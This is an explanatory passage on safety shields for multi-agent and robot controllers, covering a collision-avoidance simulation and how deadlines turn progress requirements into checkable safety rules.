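In a second simulation, four agents had to cross an area without coming too close to one another. They could observe everything relevant, and their policies had learned the task without any safety rule. The shield reduced the collision rate from 34–47 per cent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 per cent to at least 93 per cent. A collision ended the run, so preventing collisions gave the agents time to reach their targets.

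The loop rule does not guarantee progress either. If the shield stores the last 13 moves, the robot can repeat a cycle of 20 moves forever. To guarantee progress, a designer can set a deadline, such as reaching the charger within ten minutes. Unlike a requirement to reach the charger "eventually", a deadline is a safety rule, because the robot has definitely broken it if the time runs out before it arrives. The designer can add the remaining time to the state and compute the winning region as before. The region then contains only the states from which the robot can arrive in time whatever the environment does. If a person may stand in the only doorway for longer than ten minutes, the robot has no winning state on the side of the door away from the charger.
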